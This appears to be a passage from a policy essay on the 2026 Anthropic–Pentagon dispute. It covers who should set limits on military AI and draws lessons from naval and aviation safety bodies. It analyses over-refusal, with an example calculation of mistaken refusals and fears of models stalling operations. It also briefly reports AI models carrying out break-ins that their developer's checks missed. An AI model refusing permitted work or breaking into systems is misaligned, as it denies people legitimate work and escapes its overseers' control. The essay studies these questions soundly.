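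The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It presents a proprietary framework, the Energetic Paradigm, but does not disclose its internal details. Shu works at an institute named after the framework. Readers can judge the reasoning but have no evidence that the system would work in combat.

The Department has pursued part of this remedy by adding suppliers. Michael said he wanted all of the leading models on the same terms "because I need redundancy", and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported two additions in August. Replacing Claude on classified networks took longer. Hegseth had allowed six months from late February, and Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported in March that senior leaders could have an extension if needed. As of September, the Department was due to finish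 moving its classified work in October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A military can evidently replace a supplier, but a commander whose model suddenly starts refusing cannot wait seven months and needs a second model already installed and tested.

Such a spare would free a military from a supplier's veto, and it would also make it easier for an internal safety official to halt a model, because the halt would do less harm to the mission. A spare would not help against a weakness that all the models share, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A military that can switch suppliers easily may also favour whichever one refuses least.

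Version pinning has a disadvantage too, since a pinned model keeps its known faults until the customer installs a new one.

By Wei and Shu's criteria, Anthropic had less technical control than OpenAI, whose terms the Department accepted. Anthropic handed over models that did not change after delivery, while OpenAI, by its own account, runs and updates its filters in the cloud. If supplier control were the Department's only concern, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. Officials seem to have judged how each company was likely to use its control as well as how much it had.

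### What "lawful" leaves open

Proponents of this view answer fears of abuse by saying that the military must obey the law. *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), a law professor's post on Dorf on Law, argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons would currently do so little to spare civilians that using them would probably violate international law. If so, a contract for "any lawful purpose" would already exclude both, and it is unclear why the two sides fought over writing the exclusions down.

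One reason is that they disagreed about what the law forbids. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's argument that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life. Michael replied in the Pirate Wires interview that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves, and asked why he could not do the same. He also said domestic surveillance was not the Department's business and that it did not want to invade people's privacy. Both men could be sincere and still disagree about whether combining a million people's purchased records is "mass surveillance". Under a clause that permits whatever is lawful, the Department's lawyers decide that first. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the Department and other agencies already collect,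 which makes the question important in practice.

For weapons, the difficulty is applying the law to a new kind of machine. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid harm to civilians that is disproportionate to the military gain. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), autonomous weapons and AI decision aids strain these rules. Whether a system can meet them depends partly on how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, so judging its legality may first require measuring that error rate. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026) reports that in October, 17 former national security officials complained that the Department had neither explained how it could lawfully conduct mass domestic surveillance nor reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with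 its commitment to international law.

Defenders of the chain of command can reply that old laws still apply. Michael says the country's surveillance laws are robust and have been through the democratic process. If they are out of date, Congress can amend them, and a company's guess about what Congress would want has no democratic authority.

People who hold this view would have to accept Anthropic's two restrictions if Congress enacted them, because their objection is to who wrote the rules.

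This reply is sound but incomplete, because until Congress acts, the executive branch both uses the model and interprets the law, largely in secret. Wildeford accepts the principle and concludes that Congress should set reliability standards, require incident reports, oversee autonomous weapons and limit domestic AI surveillance. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll weakens the suggestion that such limits go against public opinion, though it cannot authorise a company to make policy.

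### Who tells a commander that a model is unfit

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Elections do not change a model's error rate, but leaders can decide what rate to accept. Ball accepts this much, agreeing that Amodei should not decide alone when autonomous weapons are ready. The chain-of-command principle therefore covers reliability limits in that an informed leader may overrule one, but someone must still tell the leader how reliable the model is.

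Michael answers that the government does its own checking. He told Pirate Wires that the Department and other agencies already have many restrictions and safety qualification tests. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy according to the risk. Commanders also have reason to want reliable systems, because they answer for failures, which may kill their own troops. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, offers some support for this in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He thinks Anthropic is probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons, and says those limits are why the Pentagon was not using the models that way.

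A commander can want a reliable model without knowing whether the one in use is reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a disastrous error once in 10,000 uses and that each command uses it 500 times. About 95 percent of commands will never see the error, and each of them can honestly report that the model works. Across 100 such commands, about five disasters are likely. Someone has to collect reports from all the commands to notice the pattern, and the developer can't because it doesn't see how the military uses its model.

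The developer knows from its own tests how the model has failed, but the events of 2026 gave developers reasons to keep quiet. At a meeting in February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Department had many other vendors who had "never raised" them. Anthropic's question to Palantir about the Maduro raid later became part of the case against Anthropic, although the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality of the raid or something else. A developer that is not allowed to ask how the military is using a model will struggle to warn it about untested uses.

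People who hold this view also disagree about how much a commander should be able to delegate. Wei and Shu would never let a model's output alone trigger the use of force. They want staff to be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, to see which model and data produced it, and to refer serious cases to a superior. Michael's 90-second missile defence leaves no time for any of this, so any judgement of the system's fitness has to come before the attack, while testers still have time to find its faults.

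A commander's self-interest is also a better safeguard against failures the commander will notice. A commander learns within minutes that a missile defence system has missed its target, but could rely on a model that wrongly marks thousands of Americans as security threats and never find out. Those Americans may never find out either.

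## The view that developers should keep limits of their own

A developer cannot watch what a classified system does with Americans' records, but it can refuse in advance to supply a model for that work. In February 2026, Anthropic took this position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei also wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

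As Anthropic states the view, a developer may decide which uses its model is fit for and which uses it is willing to sell the model for, and the military should accept some limits of this kind in return for using it. This does not put the company in charge of a war.

### What the developer knows

The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a January 15 email from Amodei to the Department. He wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its "understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that the company was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

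This argument depends on the developer and the Department knowing different things about a model. The Department tests each new Claude model with prompts that resemble its intended uses and compares the answers with human ones, so it may know better than Anthropic how the model performs on those tasks. But Anthropic has watched the model change during training, compared it with earlier versions and heard about failures from customers in many fields. That knowledge matters most when the model is used in a situation the Department did not think to test, which is likely in a war.

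Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons rests on these grounds. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported the partly autonomous ones that Ukraine uses. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the models more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. But he did not say what test result would end the limit.

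Judges who sided with the government share much of the premise. At a D.C. Circuit hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They treated this as a reason to let the Department exclude Anthropic. It is an equally good reason to keep every developer's unpredictable, opaque models out of weapons that no human supervises, but it doesn't follow that the developer should set that limit.

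Anthropic's own checks missed the break-ins its models later carried out, so its knowledge has large gaps. The argument can still hold, since it requires only that the developer know more than its customer about how the model fails. But the gaps mean that a developer's limits may be too loose as well as too strict, and a commander should not take the absence of a limit as a sign of safety.

### Laws that relied on scarcity

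Amodei also argued that surveillance law, which lets the government buy Americans' records without a warrant, had not caught up with AI. In an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum explains how AI can change the effect of a law whose wording stays the same. She imagines a linguist at the National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects, a skill so rare that the agency would assign the linguist only to its most important targets. With an AI system that handles every dialect at once, the agency would no longer have to choose among targets.

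The arithmetic is similar for files on Americans. If an analyst needs one day to assemble a person's records into a profile, profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts a working year of 250 days, and few agencies could spare that many. If a model needs one minute per person, a hundred copies would finish in a week. A legislature that wrote its rules when only analysts could do this work may never have considered whether to allow models to do it.

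Rostoum finds the same pattern in targeting, where the number of analysts used to limit how many targets a military could consider. AI increases the number of targets and shortens the time for reviewing each one, even if a person still approves every strike.

A developer's expertise supports only part of the case for developers' limits, because Anthropic's reasons for the surveillance limit are openly political. The District Court quotes a January essay in which Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The company also argued that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That argument explains why Anthropic would rather lose a customer, but it doesn't give the Department a reason to agree.

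### Precedents in other industries

In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) points out that contractors in high-risk fields such as aerospace and cybersecurity routinely attach testing requirements and operating limits to what they sell. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sees no reason to exempt AI. He also mentions a group of companies that pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots.

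Operating limits in aerospace are mostly reliability limits, so they are a precedent for Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. The robot pledge is a use limit, like the surveillance ban, but a public pledge is weaker evidence of what a military customer will accept.

The Department's own experience may be a better precedent. It used Claude for about two years under terms that included both restrictions. In that time it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret facility clearance. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Outside the negotiations over the restrictions, Anthropic heard only praise for Claude's performance. The military evidently found the model useful despite the limits, but they may have caused no trouble because the Department had not yet wanted to do what they prohibited.

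### Protest by the people who build the models

A developer's engineers hold much of its knowledge, and they may disagree with the executives who sign its contracts. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at its DeepMind laboratory, asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, they argued that on classified contracts even Google's representatives could not know how the military was using the company's AI, so rejecting such work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google had no part in harmful uses.

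The employees went further than Anthropic, which wanted to keep supplying the military under two restrictions. Their argument also counts against Anthropic's approach, because a company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to trust the customer to obey the restrictions.

Google signed a classified agreement the same day. Its employees had more success in 2018, when the company responded to their protest by leaving Project Maven and promising not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped the promise in 2025. Employees can influence their employer by making a contract embarrassing or threatening to leave, but that influence weakens when the employer decides it can tolerate the embarrassment or the departures.

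OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff in March that they might approve of one military action and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC report that Techdirt quotes. Altman was talking about particular operations, over which Amodei also claims no say, so he was not rejecting developer limits altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic differ more over whether a developer should insist on general limits that the law does not already impose.

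Engineers also defended Anthropic. The District Court cites a brief in which 38 people from major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would chill "professional debate" among those who best understand how AI could go wrong. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists other supporters in the D.C. Circuit case, including retired senior officers, former service secretaries, the Cato Institute and Catholic moral theologians. These supporters can oppose the punishment without endorsing Anthropic's limits. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), for example, concentrates on procurement law, free speech and the costs to contractors.

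### Three ways to keep a limit

A developer can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or enforce it by running the model for the military. These methods place very different demands on the military.

**A limit in the contract** requires the military to give up certain lawful uses before it knows whether it will need them, and to agree with the company on what terms such as "mass surveillance" mean. How much the military gives up depends on the wording. Google's contract says that its AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that, under such a phrase, those uses are unwelcome but don't breach the contract.

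**A limit trained into the model** means that the military fields a tool that may decline a request. Its great advantage over a promise is that it works in a classified facility where nobody from the company is present. Castro compares built-in safeguards to the layers of protection common in other high-risk work, where one layer may catch what another misses. Rostoum describes them as a brake on systems that would otherwise leave people with fewer and fewer decisions to make, and reports the government's reply that they are blunt instruments and interfere with lawful intelligence work.

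The government's complaint has a statistical basis. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests and only 0.5 percent of permitted ones, and a command sends it 20 forbidden requests and 10,000 permitted ones. The model will refuse 19 of the forbidden requests and 50 of the permitted ones, so nearly three quarters of its refusals will be mistakes. That share rises as forbidden requests become rarer.

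The D.C. Circuit's majority gave weight to this kind of risk when it ruled for the Department in September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Declining one request is not the same as shutting down, but the difference may not matter to an officer who needs the answer within minutes.

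Secrecy would make a trained-in limit much harder to defend. The government told the District Court that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. A developer could largely answer this concern by giving the Department a list of what it has trained the model to refuse, with test prompts and measured rates of mistaken refusal. The Department could then plan around the refusals or reject the model. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, similarly distinguished deceptive acts from a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the motive irrelevant and held that shaping Claude through training could count as manipulating it.

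**Running the model on the developer's own terms** requires the most from the military, which must depend on a continuing service, accept filters that the company can change, and probably let some of the company's staff work close to classified systems. The benefit is that the developer can correct a bad limit without training a new model. OpenAI says it supplies the Department this way. Google, by contrast, agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks, according to The Decoder. Filters on Google's terms may still catch accidents and misuse by individual staff, but they cannot block a use that the Department itself has decided on.

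### Claude's constitution and the military's Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that it uses to train Claude. The document explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and encourages Claude to refuse some requests on grounds of conscience. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A reader might assume these refusals protect the public from military misuse of Claude.

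*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) shows why that assumption is unsafe. Anthropic's constitution covers its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and states that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit" it. Anthropic also told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri, a law professor, concludes that the constitution does not govern the military's Claude at all, and that the limits Anthropic defended in February came from its contract.

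His conclusion is somewhat stronger than his evidence. A model that does not fully fit the constitution may still follow much of it, and the District Court found that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections, which include training. But outsiders cannot tell which of the commercial model's refusals remain, so the published constitution is poor evidence of what the military's model will refuse. A developer that relies on trained-in limits would need to publish the rules for the models it supplies, or at least show them to Congress. Publication could help an enemy provoke refusals, which is a reason to show some details only to people with clearances.

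A second consequence is that limits trained into a model may be no more durable than limits written into a contract. Anthropic decides how to train each specialized model separately, so a customer with enough bargaining power can press for looser training just as it can press for looser contract terms.

Abiri also cites the US strikes on Iran. Central Command used Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, to help identify targets for the strikes, even after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. Abiri takes this as proof that neither the constitution nor the contract could settle whether AI should help choose targets. The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, not target identification for human commanders, and Trump's order gave the Department six months to phase Claude out.

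Abiri's main objection is that the public had no part in writing the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for an AI constitution. Their version overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri argues that Anthropic had shown public input was feasible, and then published a new constitution that made no reference to it. The experiment did not cover weapons or military surveillance, so it cannot show whether the public would have chosen Anthropic's two limits.

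### Objections and replies

Anthropic's limits can be criticised for giving an unelected company a veto over the military. Its best answer is that it offered to leave. Its brief says that the Department "may choose its contractors", and Amodei promised to help move the military to another provider and to keep Claude available in the meantime. This answers the charge of a veto, since the military could go elsewhere, but it does not satisfy Abiri, who thinks such limits should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Castro agrees that decisions about surveillance and autonomous weapons belong in statute.

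Supporters can reply that a developer's limits fill a gap until Congress acts. This reply is convincing only if the developer says what would lead it to lift them. Amodei has written that surveillance of this kind is "incompatible with democratic values", which suggests that Anthropic might refuse even if Congress expressly approved it. Anthropic would then have to rely on its freedom not to sell, which is a good defence but doesn't depend on a gap in the law.

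Others object that a developer's refusal achieves nothing, because a more willing rival will take its place. The Department soon had agreements with eight other companies. This objection is in tension with the charge that Anthropic held the military hostage, since an easily replaced supplier has little power over the Department, but both can be true at different times. Replacing Claude on classified networks took months, so Anthropic had some leverage at first and much less later.

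The rivalry may do more harm in the long run. Castro expects that if federal work requires companies to give up all their conditions, some will leave the market and others will weaken their safeguards. The military would then depend on the developers least inclined to warn it. Supporters of developer limits can reply that a refusal at least brings the question to public attention, and Google's contract did mention the same two subjects Anthropic had fought over. If Anthropic's refusal influenced that wording, the gain was small.

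Commercial motives are harder to assess because keeping limits can both win and lose business. Anthropic might have wanted a reputation for caution that would attract other customers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, observed in July that the company was still the world's most valuable startup. By then, however, a court had been blocking many of the government's measures for four months. Anthropic estimated that their full effect would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, more than a company would need to spend for publicity alone.

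Profit seems more likely to lead developers to remove limits than to create them. Google dropped its weapons pledge. Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, but Abiri notes that the company announced personalized advertisements in January 2026. Google and Amazon Web Services each hold at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock and have their own classified agreements with the Department, so even Anthropic's owners have interests on both sides. Anyone who relies on a developer's limits therefore also relies on its future executives and investors.

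The remaining objection is that a developer may misjudge operations it cannot see. Anthropic might know that Claude misidentifies 2 percent of vehicles but not that the exhausted soldiers it would replace misidentify 5 percent. A limit meant to save lives could then lead to more deaths. Amodei replies that Anthropic restricts categories of use and doesn't judge individual missions. The company therefore doesn't need to see operations, but it also cannot tell when an exception would be safer.

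The joint research that Anthropic offered would have helped with this, because the Department could have supplied the soldiers' error rate and Anthropic could have described how the model was likely to fail outside the tests. The objection is weaker against the surveillance limit, because Anthropic does not need to see a particular operation to know that it objects to mass monitoring of Americans.

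## The view that an independent safety body inside the military can hold

A safety office inside the military could learn both the soldiers' error rate and the model's, and it would have no investors to satisfy. The case for one rests on military institutions whose technical staff have kept the power to stop an operation, in some cases for decades. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a House committee studied two of them, the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and its submarine safety program, as possible models for NASA. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, an account of the hearing, quotes a call to "institutionalize a process" that would resolve safety concerns without top managers stepping in. The chairman, Boehlert, said in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges* that earlier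 panels had recommended similar changes, which suggests that such bodies are hard to establish.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear technology. Holding both posts made him the government's central authority on nuclear power. He needed support outside his own service. Congress admired him, but he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*.

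When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, puts one director in charge of the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and serves for eight years, unless the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy agree to end the term early. The director sets and enforces the reactor safety standards, has direct access to both secretaries, and has a say in who may operate the reactors. In 1984 Congress added that the order stays in force "until changed by law", so a later president cannot withdraw it alone. Congress enacted the same clause again in December 2025, as the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) records.

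NASA (2003) described how the program works in a joint study with the Navy. Before a new ship's reactor first starts up, a team from headquarters examines the crew, and the director must then personally authorise the start. A group drawn from the shipyard, the design laboratory, the crew and Naval Reactors approves the tests. Its decisions must be unanimous, and the people who monitor the plant for it can stop any operation that looks unsafe. Naval Reactors also keeps staff at the shipyards who watch the work unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and can stop it.

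The arrangement is looser at sea, where the crew runs the reactor. A board examines each ship every year and reports to both the ship's superiors and Naval Reactors. The director's veto is therefore strongest before the ship enters service, when the reactor is off and nobody yet depends on it. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a cautious decision-maker has the most power when doing nothing is the default.

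By 2003 the program's reactors had run for a combined 5,400 years without a reactor accident. In 1991 congressional auditors read more than 1,700 of its incident reports and found mostly small matters, such as blown fuses and loose wires. A U.S. Department of Energy summary calls the program's approval of waivers "extremely rare". The record does have blemishes. For example, Defense Daily's *Navy Probing Allegations Of Cheating On Nuclear Reactor Certification* reported an investigation into whether sailors at a reactor training site, some of them instructors, had cheated on exams. But Rickover's practices have continued since his death. In April 2026 the program's director told senators that he was in his third year in the job, still interviewed hundreds of officer candidates himself, and had led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025 (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

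Naval Reactors is an awkward example of an independent safety body, because it also builds the reactors it judges. NASA found that safety was so embedded throughout the organisation that it didn't need a separate safety office. The Naval Reactors laboratories do have independent safety committees, but these can only comment, and the laboratory's general manager settles any disagreement. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003), then director, described to Congress a similar concentration of authority in one person who answers for everything.

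Concentrating authority this way worked for reactors partly because of who held it and how the program paid its suppliers. The program's engineers expect to answer for their decisions throughout their careers. Its main contractors earn a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gain little by hurrying. An AI program could concentrate authority without these reasons for caution. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* proposes a powerful head of naval AI with authority over the program's structure, training and personnel, chiefly to get AI weapons into use. That officer would be under pressure to approve the same systems they were appointed to deliver.

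### SUBSAFE

The submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, separates the engineers who set the standards from the managers who have to deliver the ship. The Navy created it after USS Thresher sank on a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the spray short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor then shut down, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

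Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. At her last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the inspection did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14 percent were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints were bad, but the Navy put the schedule ahead of this warning.

After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep any of its submarines could dive, and it set up SUBSAFE within two months. The program certifies that a submarine can keep water out and can recover if some gets in. Technical authorities set the requirements and approve any exceptions. The program manager must meet those requirements, and a separate safety office audits the work. To certify a submarine, the program manager presents the evidence with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until the problem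 is resolved. A senior officer responsible for building or maintaining submarines signs the certification, but must first confirm that everyone concurs and deal with any dissent. Each submarine goes through this process once before sea trials and again before the Navy allows unrestricted operations.

The offices judge records, such as weld forms and test results signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that without such evidence "there is no basis for certification", however good the work was. After certification, anyone who works on a covered part must document the job and show that the part is back in certified condition, and the Navy must keep to an inspection schedule for the submarine to continue diving without restriction. These requirements have a modest legal basis compared with that of Naval Reactors, since the Navy sets them in a manual and in its shipbuilding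 contracts.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program would not have prevented. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

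The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Only three of the 16 submarines, including Thresher, sank after 1945, a rate of one every six years, and submarines have improved for reasons other than SUBSAFE. But even at that lower rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about eight submarines in 50 years.

The program has also weakened from within. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that years of success had bred complacency and that staff had begun treating the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had made the safety office independent in 1985, and the loss of the shuttle Challenger the next year added urgency to the reviews. Staff still train every year with a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance command, held a memorial for Thresher's crew in 2025. In 2003 Sullivan worried about whether staff cuts would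 leave enough engineers to oversee the work.

### Range safety

Rockets carry a system that can destroy them in flight if they head towards people on the ground. Before a launch, safety staff work out where the rocket may safely go. Traditionally, a safety officer watches its path and sends the destruct command if it crosses those limits. *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a Space Force colonel as saying that the crew "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket". In October 2014, an Antares rocket carrying about 5,000 pounds of supplies for the International Space Station failed moments after leaving a NASA site in Virginia, and the safety officer triggered the destruct system before the rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative*.

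On military ranges, the power comes with control of the launch site. *SSCI 91-701*, an instruction from Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition command, assigns responsibility for safety there, and the command's *SSCMAN 91-710, Volume 1* sets requirements for anyone who wants to launch. A company that rejects these requirements can look for another site, but once its rocket is in the air, the company has no say in the decision to destroy it.

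This is the clearest case of a technical officer stopping something already under way, and that authority has survived for two reasons that may not apply to AI. People agree on the criteria before launch, so the officer can apply them without having to argue for stopping. Little is usually lost by stopping, too, because a rocket that has left its safe path has usually failed already. A commander told to switch off a model that seems to work well would lose much more.

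The Space Force has since moved to replace the officer with an automatic system. A SpaceX Falcon 9 flew with the first fully automatic destruct system on one of its ranges in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. Defense Daily reported that a 2019 memorandum set October 1, 2025 as the deadline for all launches to use such systems. Officials wanted to save money and launch more often, since the manual system needs a roomful of staff and a new set-up for every flight.

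Engineers used automation to remove the delay while keeping the veto. They could do this because the dangerous condition depends on position and speed, which instruments can measure. People now exercise their judgement earlier, when they set the limits and approve the software. A safety office that slows the deployment of AI models would face the same pressure for speed, but it could reduce far fewer dangers to a measurement.

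### Britain after the Nimrod

Fourteen service personnel died aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft on September 2, 2006. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, his task included assessing how the military compiled safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Nimrod already had one, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who compiled it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

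In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The main one was a single regulator for all three services. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) on April 1, 2010, five months after Haddon-Cave's report, according to the MAA External Audit Panel, which later checked on progress. The authority had about 250 staff in its early years, about 70 of them in new posts. Its head reported to the ministry's top civil servant, had access to the defence secretary and did not answer to the service chiefs.

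The regulator writes the rules and audits compliance with them. Under another of Haddon-Cave's reforms, designated "duty holders", mostly commanders, can stop flying in their units and are personally answerable for its safety. Britain therefore left much of the everyday power to stop flying with commanders, and an independent regulator checks how they use it.

Evidence of results is thinner than for the American programs. External auditors examined the authority in 2012 and 2014, according to the *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*, and the ministry has since placed it under a wider Defence Safety Authority. A campaigner complains on his website, *The Military Aviation Authority*, that the regulator drew its staff mainly from the Royal Air Force and consultants, although it was civilian specialists who had consistently warned of the failings. He says he supplied some of those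 warnings, so he is hardly neutral, but a regulator whose staff expect to return to the service they regulate does have a reason to go easy on it.

For AI, Britain has so far relied on officials within each part of the Ministry of Defence. In November 2024 the ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), whose cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring staff, Parliament and the public that it is safe. According to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), the directive covers governance, safety, security and assurance over a system's whole life. Each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), as reported in UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes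 report on responsible military AI*.

These officers enforce Britain's rules for dependable AI, but they work for the organisations whose AI they oversee. So far they lack the independence Britain gave its aviation regulator, which makes them more like the Pentagon's authorizing officials. Outsiders also have trouble judging the system because its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a related research tool. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence and how people work with AI.

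### What the lasting bodies have in common

These bodies seem to have kept their power more through direct access to the evidence than through legal protection. Legal protection doesn't explain it, because although Congress protects the director of Naval Reactors by statute, SUBSAFE has lasted for more than 60 years largely on a Navy manual and contract clauses. Naval Reactors has its own people in the shipyards, SUBSAFE's auditors inspect the equipment, and range safety crews had their own tracking data. None of them has to wait for an operator to report a problem. They can do what Feaver calls monitoring, and because they can also withhold permission, they don't depend on a superior to punish anyone.

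These bodies also wrote their standards before they needed them in a dispute. A program manager who wants to skip a SUBSAFE inspection has to argue against a written requirement, and the engineer only has to cite it.

Most of the bodies also keep to a narrow subject. SUBSAFE covers flooding and recovery, and leaves fire, weapons and reactor safety to other offices. Sullivan said that even mission success was only a side benefit, not its concern. An office that deals only with flooding is hard to accuse of trying to direct military operations. It also does not have to weigh safety against the mission, an argument it would often lose.

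SUBSAFE and the British regulator were created because people had died, but Naval Reactors shows that an organisation can also learn from other people's accidents. By May 2003, Naval Reactors had held its seminar on the Challenger disaster 143 times. A safety body for military AI could study the break-ins of 2026 in the same way, before a model causes a disaster on a military network.

### Safety limits that commanders also want

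All of these bodies enforce limits on reliability, and none has had to enforce a limit on use. SUBSAFE can keep a submarine in port because of a bad weld, but it does not govern where the submarine sails or what it attacks. Its record is some evidence that a military safety body could keep an unreliable model out of autonomous weapons, but almost none that it could stop the lawful surveillance of Americans. If Congress banned such surveillance, the body could inspect for violations. Without a ban, blocking the surveillance would be a political choice, and the body would have no better claim to make it than Anthropic had.

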